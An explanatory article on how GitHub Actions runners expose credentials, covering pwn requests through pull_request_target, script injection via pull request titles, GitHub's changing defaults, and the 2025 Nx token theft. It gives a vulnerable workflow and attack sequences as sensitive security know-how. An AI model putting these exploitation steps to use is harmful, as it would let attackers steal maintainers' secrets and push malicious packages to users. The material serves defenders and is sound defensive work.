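# CI/CD runners as sandboxes for untrusted code, and how they leak credentials

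## What a build runner does and which credentials it can reach

Continuous integration and continuous delivery (CI/CD) is the practice of building, testing and releasing software automatically whenever its code changes. A runner is the virtual or physical machine that does this work. A typical runner downloads a project's source code, installs the software it depends on, runs the tests and, if they pass, publishes the result. The code-hosting site GitHub offers this service as GitHub Actions, which is free for public projects; GitLab and CircleCI run competing services. According to company figures cited in *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows* (Houwing, 2026), GitHub Actions ran about 23 million jobs a day in early 2024 and 71 million after GitHub rebuilt the system behind it.

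Much of the code that a runner executes comes from people the project's owners have never met, including outside contributors and the developers of the libraries and build tools the project uses. The runner is therefore a kind of sandbox, a confined space where code can misbehave without affecting anything outside. But the same machine often holds credentials for publishing the software or accessing the owners' cloud accounts, and attackers have stolen such credentials many times. Determining whether an attacker escaped the sandbox or somebody's configuration had put the credential inside it requires knowing what a runner isolates and what it does not.

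### From a code change to a published package

Suppose a few maintainers write a small JavaScript library, keep its code in a GitHub repository and publish it on npm, the GitHub-owned registry from which JavaScript programmers download packages. Their repository contains a workflow, a text file of automation instructions. The workflow names the events that start it, such as a push (new code arriving in the repository) or a pull request (a proposed change, which almost anyone can send to a public repository). It also lists one or more jobs. Each job runs on one runner and consists of steps, which the runner executes in order. A step is either a shell command or an action, a reusable component that is often written by a third party. *Missing Security-Fix Backporting for GitHub Actions Workflows* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example workflow of about a dozen lines that fetches the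 source, installs a system library, compiles and tests the program, and uploads a test coverage report. The workflow uses two actions from other repositories.

When a maintainer merges a change, GitHub queues a run of the workflow and reads the secrets that the run may use. A secret is a credential, such as a password for a cloud account, that the owners have stored with the build service. One workflow can use up to 100 secrets from the repository, 100 from the organisation that owns it and 100 from an "environment", which is a named deployment target. GitHub waits to read the environment's secrets until a job that refers to the environment starts, and the owners can require a reviewer's approval first.

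Before each job begins, GitHub also creates a GITHUB_TOKEN, a temporary credential that nobody has to store and that works only on the repository containing the workflow. It expires when the job ends, and on GitHub's own machines it lasts at most six hours. Its permissions determine what it can do. *Granite* (Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, 2025) counts 16 kinds of content that the permissions cover, including code, packages and pull requests, and for most of these the owners can grant read access, write access or no access. A thief whose stolen token can only read a public repository learns little that was not already public, but one whose token can write to the contents can change the code. In the early years, every workflow got a token that could write to almost everything. GitHub made read-only the default in February 2023, but Houwing notes that the change applied only to new organisations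 and repositories. Owners of older ones had to opt in.

GitHub then sends the job to a runner in an encrypted message containing the list of steps and the token. A listener program on the runner receives the message and starts a worker process, which launches most steps as child processes and some in containers. *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (Fares, Gamage and Baudry, 2026) also places the handover of credentials at the point when the runner receives the job, so the credentials are on the machine before the runner fetches any of the project's code.

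The first step is normally the checkout, which copies the source code to the runner. Ma and colleagues point out that the standard checkout action also writes the GITHUB_TOKEN to disk unless the workflow's author turns this off.

Next the job installs the library's dependencies, which are the other people's packages it uses and the packages those use in turn. Until July 2026, installing them was enough to run strangers' code, because npm ran any installation script that a dependency carried. Version 12, released with GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), runs such scripts only if the project has allowed them. The block also covers packages that have no script of their own but contain a particular build file, which could start a compiler during installation. GitHub (2026) included that case when it announced the change in June. But the job then runs the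 tests, which load the dependencies and execute their code anyway, along with whatever the latest contributor changed in the library.

The last stage is the release. The npm registry must verify that the upload comes from the library's owners, traditionally by checking a publishing token, a long-lived password that the maintainers store as a secret. A job that deploys a website to Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud would hold a cloud key in the same way. The following applies if the maintainers put all of these stages into one job.

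| Stage | Code that runs | Credentials on the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the job | GitHub's runner program | GITHUB_TOKEN and the secrets that the workflow refers to, in the worker's memory |
| Checkout | The checkout action | The same, with GITHUB_TOKEN now also on disk |
| Installation | npm, and any install scripts that the project allows | The same |
| Tests | The library, contributors' changes, the dependencies | The same |
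| Release | npm's publishing command | The same, with the publishing token now also in the environment of the step |

Nothing before the last row needs the publishing token, and it is there from the first.

### Credentials that a job obtains on request

Anyone who holds a stored token can use it from any computer until it expires or someone revokes it. Projects can avoid storing a token by using OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard that lets one service confirm an identity to another. In build services, an OIDC credential is a short-lived credential that a job receives after proving its identity.

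GitHub's *OpenID Connect* describes how a job gets temporary access to a cloud provider. The owners first tell the provider which workflows to trust. When a job runs, GitHub issues an identity token that lists, among other things, the repository, the branch, the workflow and the event that triggered it. A step in the job sends this token to the provider. If the token's contents match the owners' rule, the provider returns an access token that lasts no longer than the job. The identity token is also short-lived, and GitHub's sample expires 300 seconds after it is issued.

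Package registries use the same exchange and call it trusted publishing. The npm registry accepts it from GitHub Actions and GitLab, and GitHub's *npm trusted publishing now supports CircleCI* (2026) announced support for CircleCI. Some maintainers still kept a long-lived token because a package could have only one trusted configuration, which did not suit projects with separate workflows for stable and trial versions. npm removed that limit in September 2026, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026).

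OIDC removes the need to keep a long-lived credential in storage, but it does not protect against hostile code in a job that has permission to request a credential, because any step of that job can request one. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* warns that a thief can steal an upload token before it expires, which takes at most 15 minutes, and that anyone who intercepts an identity token can exchange it for upload tokens until the identity token expires. An automated attack needs only seconds. GitHub (2025) therefore made too strong a claim when npm introduced these short-lived credentials, promising that they "cannot be exfiltrated or reused". PyPI tells maintainers to guard the workflows they trust as they would guard a token.

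### What a fresh machine separates

The owner of a secret would want jobs to be isolated from each other, and the code in a job to be isolated from that job's credentials. Build services isolate jobs from each other, at least on their own machines.

A hosted runner is one that the build service supplies. On GitHub it is normally a new virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, which GitHub creates for one job. Runners with a single processor are instead containers on a shared virtual machine, and they are less isolated from each other because they share the core of one operating system. GitHub says that an attacker cannot persistently compromise an ordinary hosted machine, or get more information from it than GitHub placed there when setting it up. This claim does not rule out theft of the job's own credentials, because they are among the things that GitHub hands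 to the machine.

A self-hosted runner is a machine that the project operates itself, perhaps because it needs special hardware or access to an internal network. A persistent runner keeps its state between jobs, so a program that one job leaves behind can spy on the next. An ephemeral runner is discarded after one job, but people often confuse registering a runner as ephemeral with wiping the machine. According to GitHub's *Requirements for self-hosted runner machines*, GitHub assigns a runner registered as ephemeral a single job and then deregisters it. The owner must still wipe the machine. An owner who destroys machines after each job without registering them as ephemeral has no guarantee that only one job ran on each. GitHub advises owners almost never to use self-hosted runners for public repositories.

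Jobs on separate fresh machines can still affect each other through files that projects deliberately let them share, for example as stored artifacts or in a shared cache.

All the steps in a job run on one machine and share its files, with no isolation between them. GitHub's *Compromised runners* explains how this exposes secrets. If the workflow puts a secret into an environment variable (a named value that the operating system gives to a running program), any code in that program can read it. If the workflow's author pastes the secret directly into a command, the runner writes the full command, including the secret, to a script on disk. GitHub clears from memory the secrets that the workflow never refers to, but what it calls "a determined attacker" can still get the others and the GITHUB_TOKEN.

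Reading another process's memory normally takes administrator rights, but steps on a hosted Linux runner have them. The sample workflow of Ma and colleagues, for example, uses them to install a library. In March 2025, an attacker gained control of tj-actions/changed-files, a popular action that lists the files touched by a change, and altered it to dump the worker process's memory and print the credentials it found to the job's log. This did not require breaking the virtual machine's isolation. Moazen and colleagues cite an estimate of 23,000 affected repositories.

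A step can have more access than it needs even when the owner gives a job only the permissions its steps require. Moazen and colleagues illustrate this with a job adapted from activeadmin, a framework for building administration pages. The first step checks out the code, the second lists the changed files, and the third comments on their formatting. The second step only needs to read pull requests, but it can also write to them because the third step must, so anyone who controlled the second step could approve a pull request in the project's name. GitHub lets owners set permissions for a workflow or a job, but not for a single step. Creating a narrower token for each step would not help, because the runner makes the job's GITHUB_TOKEN available to every step even if the workflow never passes it on.

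Hostile code that reads the secrets in a job is using access that every step in the job has, so it has not broken the runner's isolation. It would break isolation if, for example, it ran in one virtual machine and read data from another customer's.

### Why masked logs are not a boundary

Each job leaves a log, which outsiders can read if the repository is public. GitHub therefore redacts secrets from logs, essentially by searching for their exact values, so almost any change to a value defeats the redaction. For example, code can print a secret in two pieces or in Base64, a common text encoding. Secrets can also leak without an attacker. If the owners store structured data as one secret, a tool that prints a single field from it may reveal that field in full. GitHub also won't redact a new credential that a job derives from a secret unless the job's author registers it.

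Masking helps prevent accidental leaks, such as when a program lists its settings in an error message. GitHub calls it "not a true security boundary", and Houwing traces the same warning to GitHub's security researchers in 2021. An attacker who can run commands may not need the log, because they can send the unmasked secret to their own server over the network.

### The three conditions for a leak

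A credential can leak from a runner when untrusted code or text influences a job, the job can reach the credential, and there is a way to get the credential out of the runner. GitHub's 2026 security roadmap for Actions similarly describes recent attacks in which attackers get untrusted code to run, find credentials with more power than the job needed, and send them out over an unrestricted network.

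The first condition includes text because a workflow can turn text into code. Fares and colleagues describe a pull request whose title contains a shell command. If the workflow pastes the title into a script, the runner executes the command, even though the person who opened the pull request has not changed any files.

Which credentials a job can reach depends largely on the event that started it. GitHub withholds secrets from the ordinary run for an outsider's pull request, but not from a run triggered by `pull_request_target`. Pushes and issue comments can also start jobs that have secrets.

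Malicious code in a runner has seldom had trouble sending stolen credentials out. In its March 2026 roadmap, GitHub acknowledged that its hosted runners could contact any outside address and announced a firewall to restrict them. Until then, there was little more than a block list of cryptocurrency-mining pools and known malicious sites. Secrets can also leave through the build log or the repository. Moazen and colleagues report that in 2026, compromised npm packages took the GITHUB_TOKEN of the job they ran in and used its write permission to commit stolen secrets to the victims' own repositories. The token expires when the job ends, but this gives little protection because the attacker's server can receive and use it within a fraction of a second.

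A hypothetical case shows how the conditions depend on each other. Suppose the JavaScript library is in a company's private repository, so outsiders cannot read the logs. Its workflow has a test job and a release job, both with read-only job tokens. The workflow's author has declared the npm publishing token at the top of the file, which makes it an environment variable in both jobs, though the tests never use it. An attacker takes over the account of a developer who maintains a date-formatting package the library depends on, and publishes a new version containing malicious code. The next test job installs that version. When the tests load it, the malicious code reads the environment variables and sends them to the attacker's server. The attacker can then publish anything under the library's name.

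If the maintainers had pinned the dependency to the hash of the contents they had already used, the job would not have downloaded the new version, and nobody would have taken the token. The token would still have been in a job with open network access.

If they had instead declared the token only in the release job, the extra lines, which ran during the tests, could have reached only a GITHUB_TOKEN without write access. Trusted publishing would have had the same effect, as long as only the release job had permission to request the credential. PyPI recommends going further, with a publishing job that only downloads finished files from a separate build job and uploads them. This protects the credential, but code that runs during the build can still tamper with the files before the publishing job uploads them.

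Another remedy is to leave the token where it was and restrict the network, so that the test job can download source code and packages but make no other requests. The extra lines can still read the token, but their connection to the thief's server fails, and the copy disappears with the virtual machine. This is probably the hardest of the remedies to get right, because the job needs some network access. If the runner can reach the registry's upload service, the extra lines can publish a malicious version without sending the token anywhere else.

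### Where knowledge of these leaks comes from

Documentation from GitHub and the package registries is the best source on how each part should behave. But vendors write it, and it includes claims as strong as npm's promise of credentials that nobody can exfiltrate, so it should be compared with what has happened in practice.

Incident reports describe real losses, but only those that somebody noticed, and they are limited by how far back the victim's logs go and how much detail they contain. A thief who copies a token and uses it sparingly may never be noticed. After an attack on 11 May 2026, Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, gave the security firm Mandiant access to its logs for an investigation that started on 1 June. Mandiant reported "no evidence of code tampering" in the public and production repositories, which is reassuring to the extent that the logs were complete. GitHub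 concedes in its roadmap that organisations often have limited insight into what ran on their runners.

Researchers' live demonstrations avoid this problem because the researchers know exactly what they did. A demonstration proves that an attack was possible against a target the researchers selected, but it doesn't show how many other targets were vulnerable.

Evidence on frequency comes only from measurements of public repositories, which count risky patterns rather than thefts. Fares and colleagues examined 2,722 workflows from 388 repositories belonging to companies such as Microsoft, Google and NVIDIA, and Ma and colleagues drew on 24,238 projects. A scanner that reads only the workflow file also misses settings stored elsewhere, including the default permissions of the GITHUB_TOKEN, and cannot determine whether a flagged job holds anything worth stealing.

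The people who build a defence are often the ones who test it. Moazen and colleagues, for example, tested their own system against 10 attacks that they had reproduced themselves. Their results are good evidence about those attacks but weaker evidence about an attacker who has studied the system. In experiments on AI agents in build runners, the researchers usually write both the hostile text and the workflow that receives it. The models also change so fast that a result may soon describe one that few people still use.

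## What GitHub's design promises when a stranger's code runs

GitHub's documentation describes which arrangements the company meant to be safe, so it can be used to judge incidents. If an attacker steals a secret, the fault is in GitHub's design if the project followed the documentation, and in the project's configuration if its workflow did something GitHub had warned against. The boundary between the two has changed because GitHub has revised the design repeatedly since 2020. One revision fixed a weakness that had left some workflows vulnerable even after their maintainers thought they had repaired them.

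### Two triggers for one event

People outside a project cannot change its repository directly. Instead, they create a fork, which is a copy under their own account, edit it, and send the project a pull request. A workflow can respond to a pull request from a fork through either of two triggers, `pull_request` or `pull_request_target`. According to GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target*, the triggers differ in the following ways for a public repository.

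| | `pull_request` | `pull_request_target` |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow file that runs | The version in the pull request, which the outsider can edit | The version on the project's default branch |
| Code that the checkout action fetches, unless the workflow's author specifies something else | The project's code with the outsider's change merged in | The default branch, without the change |
| GITHUB_TOKEN | Read-only | The project's own, usually with write access |
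| Other secrets | None | Those of the repository and the organisation |

The default branch is the project's main line of development, and only people with write access can change it.

With `pull_request`, outsiders can change even the workflow file, so they can remove any precaution the maintainers put there. GitHub enforces its limit outside that file by withholding credentials, which means the job can run any code but has almost nothing worth stealing.

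A `pull_request_target` job is normally privileged, meaning it holds secrets or a token with write access. GitHub trusts it as much as a job that starts when a maintainer pushes code. This is reasonable as long as the job runs only code the maintainers have accepted, as it does by default. But a single careless edit to the workflow can remove that safeguard.

The restrictions on `pull_request` apply only to pull requests from forks. If a pull request comes from a branch in the project's own repository, the job gets secrets. GitHub Security Lab, the company's vulnerability research team, explains that anyone who can create such a branch already has write access to the project.

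### Why GitHub added the second trigger

The read-only token stopped workflows from doing chores such as labelling an outsider's pull request or commenting on it. GitHub (2020) introduced `pull_request_target` that August to make those chores possible. On the same day it added `workflow_run`, which starts one workflow when another starts or finishes, and gives the workflow it starts secrets and a token with write access.

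GitHub later gave a different reason for creating the trigger. In June 2026, when it restricted what such workflows could fetch, it wrote that it had created the trigger because some of them need to check out a fork's code with elevated trust. One of its examples was a test coverage report that needs a private package registry. The 2020 announcement mentions only labelling and commenting, and GitHub Security Lab likewise described the trigger as intended for pull requests that the job does not have to build or run. The earlier account is probably better evidence of the original purpose, since GitHub wrote it when it released the feature. The difference affects who is to blame for a leak, because a maintainer who builds a fork's code in a privileged job is misusing the trigger according to the earlier account, but according to the later one is using it as intended and has to find a safe way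 to do so.

GitHub also directed some users towards `pull_request_target`. In February 2021 it limited jobs started by Dependabot, its tool for proposing dependency updates, to a read-only token and withheld secrets from them, so that a compromised dependency could not capture any. GitHub (2021) told owners who still needed secrets that they could use `pull_request_target`, and linked to the Security Lab's warning about it. An owner who did this and had the job install the updated dependency would have restored the exposure that GitHub had just removed.

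### Anatomy of a pwn request

Suppose the maintainers of a small library want to test every pull request, and the tests need a package from a password-protected registry. Under `pull_request`, the tests fail for outsiders because the job doesn't have the password, so the maintainers change the trigger and write the following workflow.

```yaml
 1  on: pull_request_target
 2  jobs:
 3    test:
 4      runs-on: ubuntu-latest
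 5      steps:
 6        - name: Fetch the code
 7          uses: actions/checkout@v6
 8          with:
 9            ref: ${{ github.event.pull_request.head.sha }}
10        - name: Run the tests
11          env:
12            REGISTRY_PASSWORD: ${{ secrets.REGISTRY_PASSWORD }}
13          run: make test
```

Line 1 makes the job privileged. Lines 2 to 5 define a job called "test" and request a fresh hosted machine for it. Lines 6 and 7 run the standard checkout action.

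Without lines 8 and 9, the action would fetch the default branch, and line 13 would test code that the maintainers had already accepted. The workflow would be safe but useless, because it would never test the proposed change. GitHub Security Lab found projects that had made this mistake and classified their workflows as broken but not vulnerable.

Line 9 makes the action fetch the latest commit of the pull request instead. The outsider's files are now on the machine, but the job is still running the maintainers' version of the workflow, and nothing has executed the new files. If the job stopped here, or only searched the files for a word, the outsider would gain nothing.

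Line 13 completes the vulnerability by running `make`, a build program that takes its instructions from a file called a Makefile. The Makefile on the machine is now the outsider's, and any commands in it run with the registry password in their environment and can access the GITHUB_TOKEN. Nobody has to merge the pull request or even look at it. GitHub calls this a "pwn request", from "pwn", hackers' slang for taking control of a system.

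Deleting lines 11 and 12 would protect the password but not make the workflow safe. The job would still have its GITHUB_TOKEN, in memory and by default on disk, and in many repositories that token can change the code.

Replacing `make` with another build tool would not help either. GitHub Security Lab says an attacker can hide commands in a build script or a new test, or add a dependency that runs code when the job installs it. Maintainers would have to make sure that no program in the job treats any of the outsider's files as instructions, which is hard to judge. The Security Lab lists reformatting the contributor's code among the safe uses, but GitHub warns in its newer guidance that configuration files can also run an attacker's code. A formatter that loads plug-ins or a configuration script from the project's directory could therefore execute the attacker's code.

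The Security Lab instead recommends splitting the work between two workflows. The first starts on `pull_request`, builds and tests the outsider's code without secrets, and saves its results as an artifact, a file that GitHub stores for later use. The second starts on `workflow_run`, downloads the artifact and uses its privileges to post a comment. The outsider could have written anything into the artifact, so the second workflow must treat it as data. It can safely read a pull request number from the artifact, but running a program from it would give the outsider's code the workflow's privileges, as in any other pwn request.

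This split works when only the reporting needs privileges. It doesn't help the maintainers in the example, whose tests need the password while the outsider's code is running. For them, the Security Lab offers a stopgap in which the job runs only after a maintainer has read the change and attached a label such as "safe to test". The attacker can try to push a new commit after the maintainer attaches the label but before the job starts, so that the job runs code nobody has read.

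### Approval for first-time contributors

GitHub separately requires a maintainer to approve some outsiders' runs, a rule it designed to stop cryptocurrency mining rather than credential theft. In 2021, as cryptocurrency prices rose, people were opening pull requests whose code used GitHub's free machines for mining. GitHub (2021) responded that April by holding every workflow run on a first-time contributor's pull request until someone with write access approved it. The approval covered only the current commit, so each new commit needed its own, which avoids the weakness of the "safe to test" label.

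The rule relies on the idea that someone who has contributed once is unlikely to attack later. That is plausible for miners, who want many machines quickly and would find it tedious to earn each project's trust, but it is a poor assumption about someone who wants a particular project's credentials. The *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* from the security firm Y-Security warns that an attacker can first submit a harmless typo fix, and that once the maintainers have accepted it, the attacker's later pull requests run without approval. It recommends requiring approval for all external contributors. Owners can set the approval requirement for a repository, an organisation or a whole enterprise, according to GitHub's *Approving workflow runs from forks*.

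Even the strictest approval setting does little to protect credentials, because workflows triggered by `pull_request_target` always run without approval. Maintainers therefore review only the runs that have no secrets. Approval matters more for projects that run outsiders' pull requests on their own machines, where a stranger's code may find other things worth stealing.

GitHub added a different kind of hold on 28 July 2026, for any run in a public repository that GitHub considers suspicious. It was responding to attacks in which thieves used stolen GitHub credentials to push malicious workflow files. According to TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026), someone with write access has to approve the run in a logged-in browser session, which should stop a thief who has only an access token from approving their own run.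 GitHub has not disclosed how it identifies suspicious runs or how often it expects to be wrong, so outsiders cannot yet judge how effective the hold is.

### From warnings to safer defaults

The Security Lab had published its warning about pwn requests by February 2021, but GitHub still accepted workflows like the example above. A maintainer who had never read the warning would have seen nothing wrong.

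The first changes to the defaults limited what a thief could do with a stolen GITHUB_TOKEN. Until 2022, a workflow could approve a pull request, and its approval could satisfy a project's requirement for a reviewer. According to Houwing, GitHub added a setting that year to prevent such approvals, but left them allowed by default to avoid breaking existing workflows. In 2023, GitHub made the token read-only by default in new repositories. SonarSource, which makes code-checking tools, still advises special care with older ones. The read-only default doesn't protect other secrets, so a `pull_request_target` job in a new repository may still hold the password for publishing the code even if it can't change the code.

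The change of 8 December 2025 fixed a flaw in the design by making GitHub always take the workflow file from the default branch. Until then, GitHub took it from the pull request's target branch, which the person opening the pull request chooses. If a project had fixed a vulnerable workflow on its default branch but left the original file on an old release branch, an attacker could open a pull request against the old branch, and GitHub would run the vulnerable version with the project's current secrets. GitHub acknowledges in *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* that attackers had exploited workflows whose owners thought they had fixed them.

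GitHub also changed how it decides whether a pull request job may use an environment's secrets. Owners can restrict those secrets to certain branches. GitHub used to check that rule against the branch the proposed change came from, which the outsider names in a fork pull request. It now checks the rule against the Git ref the job runs under.

It would be unfair to blame the maintainers for either weakness, though they could have tracked down every outdated branch. In *Towards a secure by default GitHub Actions*, GitHub employees Glass and Ose (2025) invited comments on the changes. One developer replied that they had received $200 and a T-shirt for reporting the same problem in December 2021.

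Other replies show why GitHub had been slow to change defaults. Several developers welcomed the change, but one found that it had broken most of their deployments, and another asked why GitHub had not put warnings on the affected runs beforehand. A third asked how contributors could now test workflow changes without first putting them on the main branch. Users with private repositories objected that everyone who could open a pull request there was already vetted, and they wanted the repository owner to decide.

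The new rule also left the ordinary pwn request alone. If the vulnerable file is on the default branch, GitHub runs it as before.

### A checkout action that refuses

On 18 June 2026 GitHub released version 7 of actions/checkout, the action in line 7 of the example. In a `pull_request_target` workflow, it refuses to fetch code if the workflow points it at the fork or at a commit from the fork's pull request. It applies the same check to `workflow_run` workflows that follow a pull request. The example would now stop at the checkout step, before running `make`.

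Most of the workflows that needed the check weren't using the newest version, so GitHub planned to add it to the older supported versions on 16 July. TechRepublic reported at the end of July that those versions had received the update, but version 1 had not. Workflows that name only a major version, like `v6` in the example, received it automatically.

Workflows pinned to an exact hash did not receive the fix automatically, because pinning blocks improvements as well as malicious changes until the owner updates the hash. A project that followed the standard advice on pinning but then neglected its updates could remain open to pwn requests after a less careful, unpinned project had received the fix.

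GitHub acknowledges that the check has limits. It covers only code that the action fetches. If the maintainers replaced lines 6 to 9 with a direct `git` command that downloads the same commit, line 13 would still run the outsider's Makefile. The check doesn't stop a job from downloading a program that an earlier, unprivileged job built from the fork. GitHub also does not apply the check to workflows started by `issue_comment`, the trigger for comments on pull requests and issues. Some projects use this trigger to let people request a test run by typing a command.

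Owners can turn off the check with an input called `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout`, which GitHub named so that reviewers and scanners would notice it. This is better than before, when the dangerous line looked like any other, but the input doesn't show whether the person who added it had checked that the code would never run.

### Rules on who and what can start a workflow

All the measures so far leave triggers to be set in each workflow file. In its roadmap, GitHub (2026) argued that settings spread over many files are hard to audit and easy to get wrong, and proposed central policies instead. It released a preview of these policies, called workflow execution protections, on the same day as the new checkout action, and made them generally available on 17 September 2026.

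GitHub checks the policy before a run begins. GitHub (2026) explained at the preview that an event rule lists the triggers that may start workflows, and an actor rule lists the people, roles or automated tools that may start them. By default, anyone with write access can still edit a workflow file and run the edited version. With an actor rule, an organisation can let a developer contribute code without letting that developer start jobs, so an attacker who takes over the developer's account cannot start them either. Owners can also run a rule in evaluate mode, where GitHub records the runs the rule would have blocked but lets them proceed. *GitHub Separates Who Writes Code From Who Runs Your CI* (Smith, 2026) lists the additions in the September release. The most useful is probably that a rule can apply to a single workflow file, so a project can forbid `pull_request_target` in general and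 allow it for the one workflow that attaches labels.

According to GitHub's *Workflow execution protections*, a central policy "overrides any single misconfigured workflow file". That is true only when the policy forbids the workflow's trigger. Otherwise, GitHub runs the file as written, and the workflow can still fetch and build a stranger's code.

### The default block of December 2026

The organisations that set up their own policies tend to be those that already pay attention to security. GitHub therefore created a default event rule that blocks `pull_request_target` in every public repository whose owners have set no applicable policy. It ran the rule in evaluate mode first and planned to enforce it from 2 November 2026. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) postponed enforcement by a month and announced two-hour trial runs on 9 and 16 November. Affected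 workflows would fail with an error message during these runs, so that owners who had missed the announcements might notice.

Permanent enforcement was due on 2 December 2026, but GitHub had already postponed it once, so the announcement is better evidence that GitHub planned the block than that the block is in effect. It is too early to say how many projects will restore the trigger.

The most detailed response from maintainers came two weeks before the deadline, from the Python Software Foundation, which looks after the Python language and its package registry, PyPI. In *De-fanging dangerous triggers in GitHub Actions across an organization*, Fiedler and Larson (2026) supported the change and encouraged others to go further. They reported that they had removed dangerous triggers and applied policies in all three of the foundation's GitHub organisations, but further down they wrote that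 Larson was still converting a few repositories in the `python` organisation before turning the policy on there. Both are security specialists with funded time. Smaller projects may find the work harder, because an organisation on GitHub's free plan has to set the policy one repository at a time.

Fiedler and Larson also argued that the victims of past attacks had not been careless, since the unsafe version of a workflow is "one line away from the safe one". Some maintainers had reached the same view of the triggers without waiting for GitHub. Astral, the company behind the Python tools uv and ruff, calls GitHub's security defaults poor and forbids many of the most dangerous triggers in its own projects.

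The default block does not cover `issue_comment` or `workflow_run`. Fiedler and Larson consider `issue_comment` just as risky, since a job started by a comment may fetch and run the pull request's code or paste the comment's text into a command. If the block breaks a testing workflow, the maintainer could move the workflow to either trigger and keep the same vulnerability.

GitHub also exempted private and internal repositories from the block. Fewer people can open pull requests there, so an attack by a complete stranger is unlikely. But someone who steals a contractor's or employee's account gets that person's access, and may be able to reach secrets that the account's owner was never meant to see. GitHub Enterprise Server, the version that companies install on their own machines, does not have the block.

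### The case for keeping the trigger

A workflow that only labels pull requests or comments on them doesn't need the outsider's code, and `pull_request_target` gives it the access it needs in a single file. GitHub Security Lab called the trigger "a logical shortcut" for a workflow that only comments. The obvious replacement, a pair of workflows joined by `workflow_run`, is not clearly safer. It still includes a privileged job, which has to read an artifact that an outsider may have written, often just to learn which pull request to comment on. The Apache Software Foundation's *Important Security Information for GitHub Actions* rates `workflow_run` as high risk, one level below its "critical" rating for `pull_request_target`.

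The main argument against such exceptions is that workflows change, and someone may later add a test to the labelling job without realising what the trigger allows. An owner can reduce this risk by allowing the trigger in one named file and having a second person review every edit to that file.

Tests that need a secret while running a stranger's code are much harder to secure. GitHub keeps the opt-outs partly for projects with this need, but it tells owners to use them only after confirming that the job never executes the stranger's code, which a test run has to do. GitHub's other advice limits the damage but doesn't prevent the theft: give the token as few permissions as possible, include only the secrets the workflow needs, and use a machine that is discarded afterwards. GitHub has also stopped these jobs from writing to the default branch's shared cache unless the workflow's author opts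 out. If the maintainers in the example still want to test every pull request automatically, they should assume that any contributor can read the registry password, and create one that can only download the required package.

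## Incident reports: pull requests from strangers that reached secrets

Between August 2025 and April 2026, strangers stole credentials from several open-source projects by opening pull requests. Some attackers put commands in the files they proposed to change, as in the pwn request described above, and others put them in a pull request's title or a branch name. None had to break out of a runner, because the projects' own workflows ran the commands in jobs that held credentials.

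### A command in a title

Nx is a tool for building and testing JavaScript projects, with about six million installs a week. On 21 August 2025 its developers added a workflow to check that the titles of pull requests followed their format. It ran on `pull_request_target`, and one step printed the title. Nx's advisory, which OSV's *MAL-2025-41436* (2025) reproduces, shows the step:

```yaml
run: |
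  echo "Validating PR title: ${{ github.event.pull_request.title }}"
```

GitHub replaces the part in double braces with the title before it passes the script to the shell, the program that executes commands. Suppose someone opens a pull request called `Fix typo $(date)`. The shell then receives this line:

```
echo "Validating PR title: Fix typo $(date)"
```

In a shell script, `$(date)` runs the `date` command and inserts its output, so the log would show "Fix typo" followed by the current date and time. That is harmless, but the shell would also run any other command in the title. This is script injection, in which a workflow pastes an outsider's text into a script and the shell executes part of it.

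Unlike a pwn request, script injection works even if the job fetches none of the outsider's files. A maintainer looking for a dangerous checkout would have found none in the step above, and GitHub's stricter checkout action of June 2026 would not have helped. Both attacks are worthwhile only against a privileged job.

The repair is to pass the title through an environment variable, as Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper advise in *When an AI agent came knocking*:

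```yaml
env:
  TITLE: ${{ github.event.pull_request.title }}
run: |
  echo "Validating PR title: $TITLE"
```

The shell now treats the title as a variable's value and does not run commands in it, so the log shows `$(date)` as the contributor typed it.

Houwing notes that GitHub's researchers had already described script injection in 2021, and in December 2024 attackers used it against Ultralytics, a computer vision library, by putting commands in a branch name. Writers don't always distinguish script injection from a pwn request. Datadog Security Labs' *The case for GitHub Actions security after recent supply chain attacks* (2026), for example, lists the Nx attack as a pwn request, although the commands came in through the pull request title.

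### Nx: from a title to a publishing token

A security researcher posted about the flaw on X at 10:48 pm US Eastern time, about six hours after Nx had merged the workflow. Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* identifies the researcher as Adnan Khan. The developers saw the post the next afternoon and removed the workflow half an hour later. They did not see how anyone could steal a secret through it, since the job used none. But the job did have a GITHUB_TOKEN, which could write to the code because the repository still had GitHub's old read-and-write default, as Strumpflohner explains in *S1ngularity*.

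The developers had also removed the workflow from only the main branch. GitHub still ran the copies on old branches until it changed its rule that December. On 24 August an attacker opened a pull request with commands in its title, probably against one of those old branches.

The commands took the job's GITHUB_TOKEN. Branch protection prevented the token from changing Nx's main code, so the attacker used it to create a new branch with an altered copy of a script that the publishing workflow runs, then started the workflow on that branch. Nx had set up the workflow so that maintainers could start it by hand, which also lets any program with a suitable token start it through GitHub's API. The publishing job received Nx's npm token, and the altered script sent it to an outside URL. The attacker then deleted the branch and the records of the runs. Nx's audit log records the pull request at 5:04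 pm and the deletion of a publishing run at 5:11 pm, so the theft took about seven minutes.

Once the attacker held a token belonging to the Nx repository, it no longer helped that Nx had carefully guarded its publishing workflow or that GitHub withheld the workflow's secrets from forks.

The attacker waited two days before using the npm token. At 6:32 pm on 26 August the first malicious versions of Nx's packages appeared on npm, and more followed until 8:37 pm. Nx's maintainers needed a second factor to log in to their accounts but not to publish, so the attacker could publish with the token alone. The packages carried an installation script that searched the user's computer for credentials, tried to use any AI coding tools it found there, and posted the results in a public repository under the victim's own GitHub account. Some victims had never installed Nx themselves. They only had to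 open the editor VS Code, because Nx's extension for it downloaded the newest version of the package just to check its version number. Narayanan M writes in *Dissecting NX Supply Chain Attack* that the attack compromised more than 1,000 developers' systems and 2,300 secrets.

The timeline in the advisory suggests that Nx learned of the attack from a user's report on GitHub, although Strumpflohner writes that Nx detected it because the packages lacked provenance, a signed record of the workflow that built a package. The user reported the problem at 8:30 pm, a team member saw the report at 9:58 pm, and npm removed the main packages at 10:44 pm, about four hours after the first had appeared. The team then saw from the missing provenance that the packages had not come from its build system, which suggested that a token had been stolen. The missing provenance did not protect users, because npm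 also installs packages without it. The team learned how the attacker had got the token only the next afternoon, after someone pointed out the attacker's commit.

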